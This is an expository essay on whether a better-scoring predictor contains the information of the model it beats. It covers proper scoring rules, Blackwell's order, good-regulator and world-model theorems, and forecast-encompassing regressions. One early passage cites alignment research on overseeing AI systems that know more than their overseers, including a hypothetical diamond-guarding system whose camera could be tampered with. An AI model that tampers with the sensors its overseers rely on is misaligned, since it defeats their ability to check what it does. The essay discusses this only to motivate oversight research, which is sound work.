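# Whether a better predictor contains the information of the model it beats

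## What "predicts better" is taken to prove

A predictor is anything that turns an input into a forecast of an outcome. An estate agent who views a house and estimates its sale price is a predictor, and so is a formula that multiplies floor area by a price per square metre. Scientific models and neural networks are predictors too. To compare two predictors, people score their forecasts against what happened. This score is called a loss, and it is lower when the forecast is better. If the agent says 300,000 and the house sells for 310,000, the error is 10,000, and one common loss is the square of that error. The average of this loss over many houses is the mean squared error.

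Probability forecasts need a more careful choice of loss, because under some losses a forecaster does better by exaggerating. Suppose a weather forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent, and her loss is the absolute difference between the probability she states and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for none. Her expected loss is 0.42 if she says 70 percent but only 0.30 if she says 100 percent. If the difference is squared, her expected loss is 0.21 if she says 70 percent and still 0.30 if she says 100 percent. This squared loss, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting the probabilities she believes. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) point out in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that a forecaster who wins under one proper scoring rule will not necessarily win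 under another.

### The inference

Let A and B be two predictors of the same outcome. People often reason like this:

1. A has a lower loss than B.
2. So A contains the information that B has.
3. So A represents that information the way B does.

Hardly anyone states outright that a better predictor contains the information of the model it beats, but parts of the argument are in print. The essay *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) argues that if AI models can accurately predict human judgments, their weights effectively contain the tacit knowledge behind those judgments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any given series of actions, including actions that tamper with the camera. They argue that if it predicts the picture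 correctly even after tampering, it must in some sense "know" about the tampering.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* makes a similar argument about a model's internal structure. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules. In the paper's hypothetical example, scientists train a model on sensor readings from such a grid. Because the model reproduces a surprisingly frequent pattern in the readings, they expect gliders to correspond to some structure inside it.

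These arguments infer knowledge from one model's accuracy, without comparing it to another model. The comparative version adds that if model A predicts better than model B, A must also have whatever information B used, or it would not have predicted better.

The quick version of the argument goes from "A contains the information" to "A represents it as B does" and skips two questions. The first is whether anyone can extract the information. A phone book sorted by surname contains the owner of every listed number, but someone who has only the number may have to read the whole book to find the owner. *Introduction to inaccessible information* raises the same worry about AI models, whose internal information may be hard to extract. The second question is whether A uses the information, in the sense that its forecast would change if the information did. An estate agent may know the name of the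 seller's dog and be able to tell you at once if you asked, but the name doesn't affect her estimate of the price.

Much research relies on this inference. Researchers who compare neural networks with scientific theories use it when they take a network's better score as a sign that the network has whatever the theory got right, plus something the theory missed. Others write plain-language explanations of what a network is doing and grade them by how well a reader can use them to predict what the network does. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applies a related standard to a more mathematical kind of explanation, saying that if researchers could explain how a large model works, their predictions of its behaviour should agree with experiment. Proposals for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers also need the inference. For example, *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning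 the Prior’)* proposes searching for the instructions that best help a human predict the training data, in the hope that these instructions will convey what a model could have learned from the data.

### Outputs, states and what it means to contain

To check the inference, we need to distinguish a predictor's output from its state. The output is the forecast, and the state is everything the predictor holds internally when it gives that forecast. For the estate agent, the state is all she noticed and remembers about the house. For a network, it is all the numbers computed on the way to the answer.

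Satopää and colleagues give an example in which the best joint forecast depends on whether two forecasters have the same information. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads, and each puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the best joint forecast is still 2/3. If they watched two separate flips, it is 4/5, because a fair coin comes up heads twice in a row only a quarter of the time. The forecasters' outputs are identical in both cases and only their information states differ, so the outputs alone can't show which joint forecast is right.

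With states in hand, "A contains B's information" can mean two things. Write *a* for A's state, *b* for B's state and *Y* for the outcome. A contains B's predictive information if, once *a* is known, *b* cannot improve the forecast:

P(*Y* | *a*, *b*) = P(*Y* | *a*)

Full containment is a stronger condition than predictive containment. It holds if *b* can be computed from *a*, including any part of *b* that has no bearing on the outcome. Suppose two agents are predicting the price of a house. The first knows the street and the condition of the rooms, and the second knows the street and the name of the dog that lives there. Assuming dogs' names don't affect house prices, the first agent has all of the second's predictive information. She doesn't have all of the second's information, because she can't work out the dog's name from what she knows. Full containment always implies predictive containment,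 but this example shows that the converse is false.

Neither definition requires A to be closer to the truth every time. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano rejects "more accurate about every quantity" as a definition of "better informed" because no set of beliefs could achieve it. Even learning a true fact will push some estimates the wrong way. For example, an agent who hears that a house has a new roof raises her estimate of its price, and then the house sells for a low price. Christiano's own definition uses an observer who learns both sets of beliefs. If the observer would still expect the quantity to be where the first set puts it, whatever the second set contains, then the first has captured everything useful in the second. This is close to predictive containment, but unlike the formula above, it depends on the observer's own beliefs.

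A predictor also has a representation, the internal form in which it holds its information. In a network, this might be the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers that layer passes on. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps track of the diamond with a label such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A model might instead store what is at each point in space. Going through the points one by one recovers the person's label, so the model has the information, but in a form the person would not recognise.

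A predictor's forecasts alone cannot show how it represents information. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, notes that one can add unused coordinates to a representation, or transform them, without changing any predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace back to the philosopher W. V. Quine the general problem that models with exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures. They also point to signs that this happens less than it might. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they divided the world into very different categories from the adults around them, and different modern networks seem largely to converge on common representations. So it may often be correct to infer that a predictor containing another model's information also represents it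 in a similar way, but that inference needs evidence beyond a lower loss.

### A clear win with nothing carried over

The step from a lower loss to containment fails in a much simpler way. Let *Y* be the amount by which a house sells above or below the local average, in tens of thousands, and suppose it is the sum of three independent parts, each zero on average:

*Y* = *S1* + *S2* + noise

*S1* is the effect of the street, *S2* is the effect of the rooms, and the noise comes from which buyers happen to turn up. Their variances are 4, 1 and 1. Agent A has only the address, and Agent B has only photographs of the rooms.

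The best forecast under squared error is the average outcome given the available information. For A that is *S1*, because *S2* and the noise both average zero. A misses by *S2* plus the noise, and since the variances of independent quantities add, its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. B forecasts *S2* and misses by *S1* plus the noise, so its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5.

| Who forecasts | Forecast | What the forecast misses | Mean squared error |
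|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no information | 0 | *S1*, *S2* and noise | 6 |
| B, who sees only the rooms | *S2* | *S1* and noise | 5 |
| A, who sees only the street | *S1* | *S2* and noise | 2 |
| Someone who sees both | *S1* + *S2* | noise | 1 |

A predicts clearly better than B but has no information about *S2*. Because *S2* is independent of everything A has seen, nothing in A's state could reveal it. B's error is two and a half times as large as A's, yet B has the information that would cut A's error in half. The losses rank the agents by how much of the variation in price each can account for, and price varies more with the street than with the kitchen. They don't show whether the two agents account for the same part of that variation.

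The set-up is a small case of a model from *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025), with an added noise term that no expert observes. *Robust forecast aggregation* studies how to combine experts when the outcome is a sum of independent signals and each expert observes some of them. The point matters to people who combine forecasts, because the method in *Partial Information Framework* (2015) gives more weight to forecasters who have unique information and less to those whose information overlaps with others'.

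In the house example, each agent's forecast reveals the agent's whole state, so anyone can add the two forecasts and reach the error of 1. Forecasts often reveal less. Frongillo and colleagues describe experts who each have a private signal and also share a common one. With two experts and three signals of variance 1, the outcome is *X1* + *X2* + *X3*; one expert reports *X1* + *X3* and the other *X2* + *X3*. Adding the reports counts *X3* twice. If the signals are normally distributed, the best possible weighting of the two reports (two thirds of each) still leaves an error of 1/3. But if the first expert is also asked to predict the second's report, she answers *X3*, since she expects *X2* to be zero. Subtracting that answer from the sum of the reports gives the exact outcome. The experts' states together contained all the information needed, but their forecasts did not reveal it, so even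 a test that combines forecasts can miss information a predictor has.

### Why the inference tempts people

The house example is arguably too easy, since the agents looked at different things. In many comparisons, both models receive the same input. For example, a network and a theory may forecast the same list of gambles, or two classifiers may label the same photographs. When the input is shared, a version of the inference is true.

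Suppose A is an optimal predictor, meaning that no other predictor with the same input has a lower expected loss. B computes its state from that input too. If combining B's state with A's improved the forecast, a predictor could compute both states from the input and beat A, which contradicts the assumption that A is optimal. B's state therefore can't improve A's forecast. Sevetlidis proves results of this kind, in which the loss determines how much information the guarantee covers. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves a related result for representations that lose nothing relevant to the prediction.

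The argument needs both of its conditions. Agent A's predictions were already optimal given only the address, but A still knew nothing about the rooms. Now suppose both agents have the full file, with the address and the photographs, but out of habit A reads only addresses and B looks only at kitchens. The errors are again 2 and 5. Satopää and colleagues' framework allows for this, because forecasters with the same information may choose to use different parts of it. Their example is a forecaster who uses only economic indicators to predict whether a president will win re-election.

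The same can happen with trained classifiers. In an example from *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs happens to stand on snow. A rule that looks for a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog fits the labels well, and so does a rule that looks for white pixels in the lower half of the picture. If a few of the dogs were blurred, the white-pixel rule would fit the labels better, even though it takes the same photographs as input and contains no information about dogs.

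Optimality is usually harder to establish than beating B, because an optimal model must do at least as well as every predictor that could take the same input, including those nobody has built. In the house example, we stipulated that the noise has a variance of 1, so we know that A's error of 2 leaves room for improvement. An agent with real sales records would see only the error of 2, and could not tell from that number how much of it was noise.

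## When better prediction guarantees that the information is there

An optimal predictor must hold enough information to give the best forecast for every input, but it need not hold any more. How much it needs depends on the loss. Sevetlidis calls a representation Bayes-sufficient if some rule can turn it into a best action for almost every input. An action is whatever the loss scores, such as a label, a price or a probability, and a best action has the lowest expected loss given the input.

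Write *h*(*x*) for the representation of an input *x*, and *r*(*x*) for the best action. Suppose each input has only one best action. Then the representation supports optimal prediction exactly when there is a function *c* such that

*c*(*h*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*)

for almost every input. In other words, one can compute the best action from the representation. The proof is short. An optimal predictor that reads only *h*(*x*) has to output the best action, and since there is only one, that predictor is itself the function *c*. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, but it's useful because it pins down what an optimal predictor must hold, which is sometimes very little.

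### What each loss requires

Sevetlidis gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome and two inputs. The chance of "yes" is 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for the other. If the loss counts only wrong labels, "yes" is the best prediction for both, so an optimal classifier can treat the two inputs as identical.

Under log loss it can't. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the two inputs are equally common. A predictor that can't tell them apart does best by giving a probability of 0.75 for both, and its average loss is 0.811 bits. A predictor that can tell them apart can reduce its average loss to 0.640 bits.

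This limits the argument that no predictor can improve on an optimal one with the same input. Suppose classifier A is optimal, in that no predictor with the same input is more accurate, but it treats the two inputs as identical. Forecaster B can tell them apart but mislabels some other inputs. A is then more accurate than B, but B has information about the outcome that A lacks.

Sevetlidis works out the requirement for the common losses:

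| Loss | What an optimal predictor must be able to produce |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | The most likely label |
| Squared error | The average outcome |
| Brier score, yes-or-no outcome | The probability of "yes" |
| Log loss, several labels | The probability of every label |

To minimize expected squared error, a predictor needs to know only the average outcome, not how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose a house will sell for 400,000 if the council grants planning permission and for 200,000 if it doesn't, with equal chances. An optimal agent predicts 300,000, as she would for an ordinary house that is sure to sell for about that much. She can make both predictions without knowing which house is the gamble.

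Log loss requires A's state to determine the probability of every outcome given the input, which is enough for A to contain the predictive information of any B with the same input. Shen and Dong (2025), in *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks*, use nearly the same condition to define a sufficient representation, and note that replacing the input with such a representation leaves the best achievable loss unchanged. They also note that any one-to-one transformation of the input meets the condition. A scrambled copy of the input would therefore meet it, however hard the copy was to read.

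Even under log loss, an optimal predictor doesn't need to represent the reasons behind a probability. Suppose two patients each have a 20 percent chance of a heart attack, one because he smokes and the other because of an inherited condition. A predictor of heart attacks can represent both patients identically and remain optimal. If A does this and B's state includes the diagnosis, A contains B's predictive information about heart attacks but not all of B's state.

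The theorem also requires the best action to be unique. Suppose two drugs work equally well for one patient, while only the first works for another. A doctor who gives both patients the first drug makes the best choice each time without knowing how they differ, so a second doctor who knows the difference may do no better.

Sevetlidis also tested whether trained networks keep the information their loss requires. In the artificial data, a hidden sign determined which of two labels was more likely, and a hidden level with five values determined by how much. The networks received a noisy signal that revealed the sign strongly and the level weakly. Some learned to output the more likely label, and others learned to output its probability. Sevetlidis then froze the networks and trained probes, which are small models that predict a chosen quantity from a representation.

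The probes recovered the sign almost perfectly from every trained network. They recovered the level from label-trained networks with a narrow layer 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing among five values. They recovered the sign and level together 21 percent of the time from those networks and 48 percent of the time from narrow networks that had learned probabilities. Widening the layer in the label-trained networks raised the rate for sign and level together to 37 percent, although the extra information didn't help predict the label.

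So the loss sets a minimum on the information a network keeps, and a network with spare capacity may keep more. A second experiment used photographs of 277 species in 40 biological families, with networks trained to name only the family. A probe could name the species 43 percent of the time from a wide network and 32 percent of the time from a narrow one. Much of that species information was probably there before the family training, because the networks started from one already trained on other photographs, and a probe on that original network reached 46 percent.

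### Winning on every loss

Winning on one loss requires little of A, so we could instead require it to win on every loss. The statistician David Blackwell studied this in the early 1950s. He defined one signal as at least as informative as another if anyone making a decision would do at least as well with it, whatever the choices and stakes.

Blackwell's theorem, which *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) sets out, connects this to a fact about the signals themselves. A is at least as informative as B exactly when B's signal is a garbling of A's. This means that someone could take A's signal, add random noise that doesn't depend on the outcome, and get a signal with the same statistics as B's:

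P(*b* | *y*) = Σ*ₐ* *g*(*b* | *a*) P(*a* | *y*)

Here *y* is the outcome and *g* is the noise, which gives the chance of producing *b* from each value *a*. If such noise exists, anyone who has A's signal can add it herself and then do whatever B's owner would have done, so she can't be worse off. The other half of the theorem, which is harder to prove, is that if no such noise exists, B's signal is better for some decision.

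DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied the idea to weather forecasters. They consider forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that it rains on 70 percent of the days for which they say 70 percent, and likewise for every other number they use. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

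DeGroot and Fienberg call calibrated forecaster A at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if adding noise to A's forecasts can produce calibrated forecasts with the same frequencies as B's. They show that this is the same as Blackwell's comparison. Roughly, the more refined forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 and 100 percent while staying calibrated, and scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule.

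Many pairs of signals fail this demanding standard in both directions. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have an infection. Test A is correct 80 percent of the time for both infected and healthy patients. Test B is positive for half the infected patients and never for a healthy one.

After a positive result on A, the chance of infection is 0.8, and after a negative result it is 0.2. When B lights up, the patient certainly has the infection. This happens for a quarter of all patients. Among the other three quarters, one patient in three has the infection, so a forecaster with test B says 1/3. These are the scores:

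| Score | Test A | Test B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.167 | A |
| Log loss in bits (lower is better) | 0.722 | 0.689 | B |

B makes no error when it lights up, so its accuracy is 1/4 + (2/3 × 3/4) = 3/4 and its Brier score is 3/4 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/6. B does better on log loss because being certain and right improves that score a lot.

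These scores are enough to show that neither test is a garbling, or noisy copy, of the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) explains that if each of two signals is strictly better for some purpose, neither can be a noisy copy of the other. We can also check directly that B is not a noisy copy of A. To imitate B, a noisy copy of A would have to come out positive sometimes, but never for a healthy patient. Healthy patients can get either result on A, so whichever result made the copy positive would sometimes make it positive for a healthy patient.

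Adding noise to B can't reproduce A either. B is always dark for healthy patients, so to match A's 20 percent positive rate among them, a noisy copy of B would have to come out positive 20 percent of the time when B is dark. It would then also come out positive for 20 percent of the infected patients for whom B is dark. Even if it came out positive every time B lit up, it would catch only 60 percent of infected patients, while A catches 80 percent.

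Which test a doctor should choose depends on the treatment. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an infected one, she should choose A. But suppose the treatment does one unit of good to an infected patient and nine units of harm to a healthy one. Treating a patient who tests positive on A then has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so she would never treat anyone, and the test is useless to her. With B, she can treat the quarter of patients who test positive and harm nobody. If the two tests make their errors independently, using both brings accuracy to 0.85 and log loss to about 0.50 bits, so each test adds information that the other lacks.

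Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of signals unranked, so *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes a looser version that ranks more of them. But Blackwell's order is already too loose to establish that one signal contains the information in another.

### A noisy copy is not the real forecast

If A does at least as well as B on every decision problem, then by Blackwell's theorem, adding noise to A's forecasts can produce forecasts with the same statistics as B's. But B's actual forecasts need not be noisy copies of A's. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) warns that someone who already has the more refined expert's forecast will often still learn something from the other expert's.

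He illustrates this with two calibrated experts who only say 1/4 or 3/4 and whose forecasts together are perfect. This happens if each expert says 3/4 on three quarters of days, independently of the other, and it rains exactly when they agree.

| First expert | Second expert | Share of days | Rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | No |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | No |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/16 | Yes |

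When the first expert says 1/4, it rains on 1 day out of 4, and when she says 3/4, it rains on 9 days out of 12. She is therefore calibrated, and by symmetry the second expert is too. Their records are identical, so each is at least as refined as the other and they tie on every loss. Yet someone who hears both can predict the rain without error, so neither expert contains the other's predictive information.

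This is because Blackwell's order depends only on how each forecaster's statements relate to the rain, not on how the two forecasters' statements relate to each other. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) says the order requires only that some joint distribution of the two signals has the right form, even if a different one produced the data.

DeGroot and Fienberg give the condition that uses the real joint distribution. A is sufficient for the pair of forecasters exactly when the chance of rain given both forecasts equals the chance given A's alone. This is predictive containment, with forecasts in place of states. It implies that A is at least as informative as B in Blackwell's sense, but the converse doesn't hold. So a table of separate scores can rule out containment, as it does for the two tests, but can't establish containment unless one also knows that A is optimal for an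 input the two share.

### Predicting many things at once

An optimal predictor of heart attacks can treat the smoker and the patient with the inherited condition alike because it forecasts only one thing. If it also forecast lung cancer, it would have to distinguish them. Several results use this idea to show that a predictor with enough different things to forecast must contain a great deal of information.

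Computational mechanics is a theory of how processes generate patterns over time. For a process that emits a sequence of symbols, it groups together all the past sequences that give the same probabilities for the entire future. Each group is called a causal state. Despite the name, the definition uses only probabilities and doesn't involve cause and effect.

For example, a lamp might repeat the pattern off, off, on. An observer who has just seen it turn on expects it to be off next, and so does one who has seen it turn on and then off for one step. These two histories can share a state if the observer only has to forecast the next step. But the first is followed by two off steps and the second by only one, so forecasting the whole future requires separate states. The lamp has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle.

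If a summary of the past forecasts the whole future as well as the full past does, it must determine the causal state. A summary that gave the same value for two pasts from different causal states would have to give both the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least one of them. It would then do worse on log loss than the full past. A summary may also hold information beyond the causal state, such as how many times the lamp has flashed since installation. Researchers have looked for a related kind of state, the belief state, inside transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

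So if A is a maximally predictive summary of the past and B is a theory that tracks the lamp's position in the cycle, A contains all the information in B's variable. A may store the position in a different form. Results on natural latents address when two predictors must also share variables.

### Regulators and agents

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, make a similar argument about systems that act, but their theorem is much weaker than their claim. They claim that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond part by part. The best and simplest thermostat, for example, would have to be a model of the house. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that the best regulator responds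 to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that responds to every state in the same way would meet that condition.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem by adding a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores something from it, and later receives a second input that determines which decision it faces. It must then act well using only the second input and what it stored.

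Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the morning and writes a note, and in the afternoon she must answer a colleague's question using only that note. Suppose also that the possible questions are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the patient would call for different answers to at least one of them. If the doctor's answers are always the best possible, the note must determine what a perfectly rational reader of the morning's data would believe about the patient. If two different beliefs led to the same note, she would answer every question the same way in both cases, and at least one of those answers would not be the best possible.

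If the note must also be as short as possible, it holds exactly that belief. The shortness condition only rules out extra material, so the note contains the belief even without that condition. This conclusion depends mostly on the variety of questions, and a system that performs one narrow task usually won't face enough variety.

Richens and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require the agent to be optimal. Their agent moves through an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and can see which one it's in. It pursues goals made of a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.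 The error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent has to choose between two targets. For example, a lever might open a gate with an unknown probability, and the agent has to pull it 100 times. Before it starts, it must choose whether to aim for the gate opening at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A good agent picks "more than" when *k* is small and "at most" when *k* is large. The value of *k* at which it switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of the probability that the gate opens. The agent could not make these choices well without that information, so whatever produces them must contain it.

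With 100 pulls, the goal has a depth of about 200. For an optimal agent, the bound on the error is about 0.05 if the gate opens half the time and about 0.003 if it opens once in a thousand pulls. The second bound is three times the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the theorem while assuming the gate never opens. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect performance need not learn rare transitions.

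They also show that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can extract a useful bound on the environment's probabilities from its choices. Their experiment with 20 states and 5 actions shows that the method can work when the theorem's assumptions are not met. The trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, but the average error of the extracted model was low. That error fell at the rate expected from the theorem as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

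Like *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, this result supports containment only for an agent that does well across many tasks. If B is an accurate table of the environment's probabilities, a sufficiently capable A holds the same probabilities to within the bound. But Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that the agent's choices encode this model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two targets already has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices carry no information about the gate. Cifuentes also shows that a far smaller set of goals is enough, namely those that offer two alternatives.

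The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe which state it's in, even if every state looks the same. The goals still refer to the real states, so the agent needs the real probabilities to choose the better target, even if it never observes whether it succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the conclusion fails. An agent that always observes the same thing can be optimal for goals about its observations without containing any information about the underlying world. Similarly, a predictor scored only on its observations doesn't need information about hidden facts that make no difference to those observations, because such facts can't affect its score.

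### Containing B limits how badly A can lose

All these results start from how well A performs and conclude something about its contents. There is also a result in the other direction, and it needs no assumptions about the world at all. Suppose A is a Bayesian mixture: it starts with a weight for each of several predictors, forecasts with their weighted average, and after each outcome raises the weight of those that predicted it well. Let *w* be the weight it gives B at the start. Over any sequence of outcomes, the probability that A gives to the whole sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that its members give, so it is at least *w* times B's. Taking negative logarithms gives

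A's total log loss ≤ B's total log loss + log(1/*w*)

Suppose it rains for ten days in a row. B gives rain a 90 percent chance every day, and its total loss is 1.52 bits. Another predictor gives it 50 percent every day and loses 10 bits. A mixture that starts with equal weights on the two loses 2.52 bits, about one bit more than B. However long the sequence went on, the gap would never exceed log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If B had started with a weight of one in a thousand, the mixture's total loss could never exceed B's by more than 10 bits, which over 10,000 forecasts is at most 0.001 bits per forecast.

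The bound can show that a mixture A gave B very little initial weight. If A's total loss is 30 bits higher than B's, then A's initial weight on B was less than about one in a billion. But when A beats B, the bound can't show whether A includes B. A mixture that includes B can beat it, but so can a predictor that doesn't include B, as when the agent who saw only the street beat the agent who saw only the rooms.

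### Almost optimal is much weaker than optimal

Sevetlidis's theorem covers exact optimality only, and leaves it to future work to relate a small excess loss to how much of the required information is missing. For log loss, one can get a simple bound. Let ε be the amount by which A's average log loss exceeds that of an optimal predictor with the same input, and suppose that A and B both compute their states from that input. Write H(*Y* | *a*) for the lowest average log loss that any forecast based on A's state can reach. Then the average amount that B's state can add is

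H(*Y* | *a*) − H(*Y* | *a*, *b*) ≤ H(*Y* | *a*) − H(*Y* | *x*) ≤ ε

The first step holds because the full input *x* is at least as useful as the two states together, and the second holds because A's actual loss can't be lower than the best loss its state allows. So if A is nearly optimal, B has little predictive information that A lacks, on average.

A small average difference in log loss can include a large difference on rare cases. Suppose that one patient in 10,000 has an enzyme deficiency, and that a drug always makes these patients ill. A predictor with information about the deficiency assigns a probability of 1 to their becoming ill, while a predictor without it assigns 1/4. Lacking that information adds log₂(4) = 2 bits to the log loss for each of these patients and nothing for anyone else, so the average increase is 2/10,000 = 0.0002 bits per patient.

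A predictor could lack a hundred unrelated facts of this kind and still be within 0.02 bits per patient of optimal. It could also beat a rival that has all of them by gaining slightly more than 0.02 bits per patient elsewhere, for example by estimating the risks of common illnesses a little better. But for patients with the deficiency, the missing fact may be the most important one about the drug.

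The gap would also be hard to notice from the scores. If two predictors agree on everything except the deficiency, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits per patient. It would take about 40,000 patients for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, and only about four of them would have the deficiency. If the predictors also differ on ordinary patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, it would take 25 million patients.

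## Testing whether the weaker predictor still adds information

Separate scores can't show whether A has B's information, so the natural next step is to score the two forecasts together. Collect both predictors' forecasts for the same cases and wait for the outcomes. The cases must be fresh, meaning that neither predictor has learned from them. Then find the weights that make a combination of the forecasts fit the outcomes best:

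outcome = *c* + *u* × (A's forecast) + *v* × (B's forecast) + error

This is an ordinary linear regression, in which *c* corrects any constant bias. If *v* is zero, B's forecast adds nothing to A's, and economists say that A encompasses B. If *v* is clearly not zero, B's forecast usually contains information that A's lacks, even if B is much less accurate on its own.

The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* gives a clear example using 112 quarters of artificial data. The better forecast has a mean squared error of 0.17 and the worse one 8.81. In a regression on both forecasts, the better one gets a weight of 0.852 and the worse one 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013. That second weight is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the better forecast encompasses the worse one.

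In the house example, by contrast, the best weights on A's street forecast, *S1*, and B's rooms forecast, *S2*, are both 1, so B's forecast is worth adding at full weight despite its higher loss.

The regression compares outputs, so even a clear weight on B doesn't show that A's state lacks the information. If an agent noticed the new kitchen but ignored it when she named a price, B's forecast would still improve hers, even though her state contains that fact.

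### From mixing forecasts to testing them

The test grew out of a practical question, which was how to mix two forecasts into a better one. Bates and Granger took this up in 1969, with weights that sum to one, so that giving B a tenth of the weight leaves A with nine tenths. Write *MA* and *MB* for the two mean squared errors and *C* for the average product of the two predictors' errors. The best weight on B is then

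(*MA* − *C*) / (*MA* + *MB* − 2*C*)

B's own error appears only in the denominator. It affects the size of B's weight, but that weight is positive whenever *C* is smaller than *MA*. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive an equivalent formula for probability forecasts and use it to separate whether B should replace A from whether B can improve A, two questions that people often merge. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about teams of forecasters, where a weak member with uncorrelated errors can add more than a strong but redundant one. For example, a third agent who also sees only the street has an error of 2, far below B's 5, but adds nothing to A.

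In 1986 Chong and Hendry turned the idea into a test of a model. According to *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006), they proposed it for large economic models on which more conventional checks may be infeasible. They regress A's errors on B's forecasts. If B's forecasts help predict those errors, they contain information that A's lack.

Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, left both weights free, as in the regression above. They compared forecasts of real GNP growth from several kinds of model and allowed no forecast to use information from after its date, because a model fitted in 1986 could otherwise get credit for hindsight in its forecasts for 1980. A model that forecast the components of GNP separately had information that the best model of the aggregate series lacked. The aggregate model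 also had information that the components model lacked when forecasting four quarters ahead, but not when forecasting one quarter ahead. In *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, Fair and Shiller applied the same regression to forecasts that people had issued in advance.

In 1998, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a test of whether a weight is significantly different from zero. Forecast errors are often larger in some periods than in others, which can make an ordinary regression's standard errors wrong. Their test multiplies A's error in each case by the difference between A's error and B's. The average of these products is zero if A encompasses B under weights that sum to one, and in the house example it is 2 − 1 = 1. The test compares this average with how much the products vary across cases, and corrects for small samples.

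### Which weights to allow

These versions of the regression differ in which weights they allow, and in the house example the choice matters a lot.

| Weights allowed | Weight on A | Weight on B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights that sum to one | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| A's weight fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both weights free | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combination misses 0.2 × *S1*, 0.8 × *S2* and the noise, so its error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 + 1 = 1.8. Someone who used only this version would conclude that B's information is worth 0.2, when it is worth 1.

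The weights on A's and B's forecasts shouldn't be forced to sum to one, because each agent knows about a different part of the price. Each has already assumed that the part she can't see is average, so shifting weight from A to B throws away some of what A knows about the street. Weights that sum to one make sense for two measurements of the same thing, such as two surveyors' measurements of a wall, where the best estimate lies near their average.

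The restriction also makes B's contribution harder to detect. With *n* houses, B's restricted weight of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.6/√*n*, while its free weight of 1 has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. The restricted test therefore needs nine times as many houses to reach the same confidence.

Requiring the weights to sum to one can also make B seem useful when B has no information to add. Suppose A exaggerates and forecasts 1.5 × *S1*. Her error rises to 3, because she now misses by half of *S1* as well as by *S2* and the noise. Suppose B has never seen the house and always forecasts the local average, which is zero. The best weights are then 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, which reduce the error to 2. The error falls only because the 2/3 weight shrinks A's forecast back to *S1*. With free weights and a constant, the regression can shrink A's forecast without B, and B's constant forecast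 adds nothing.

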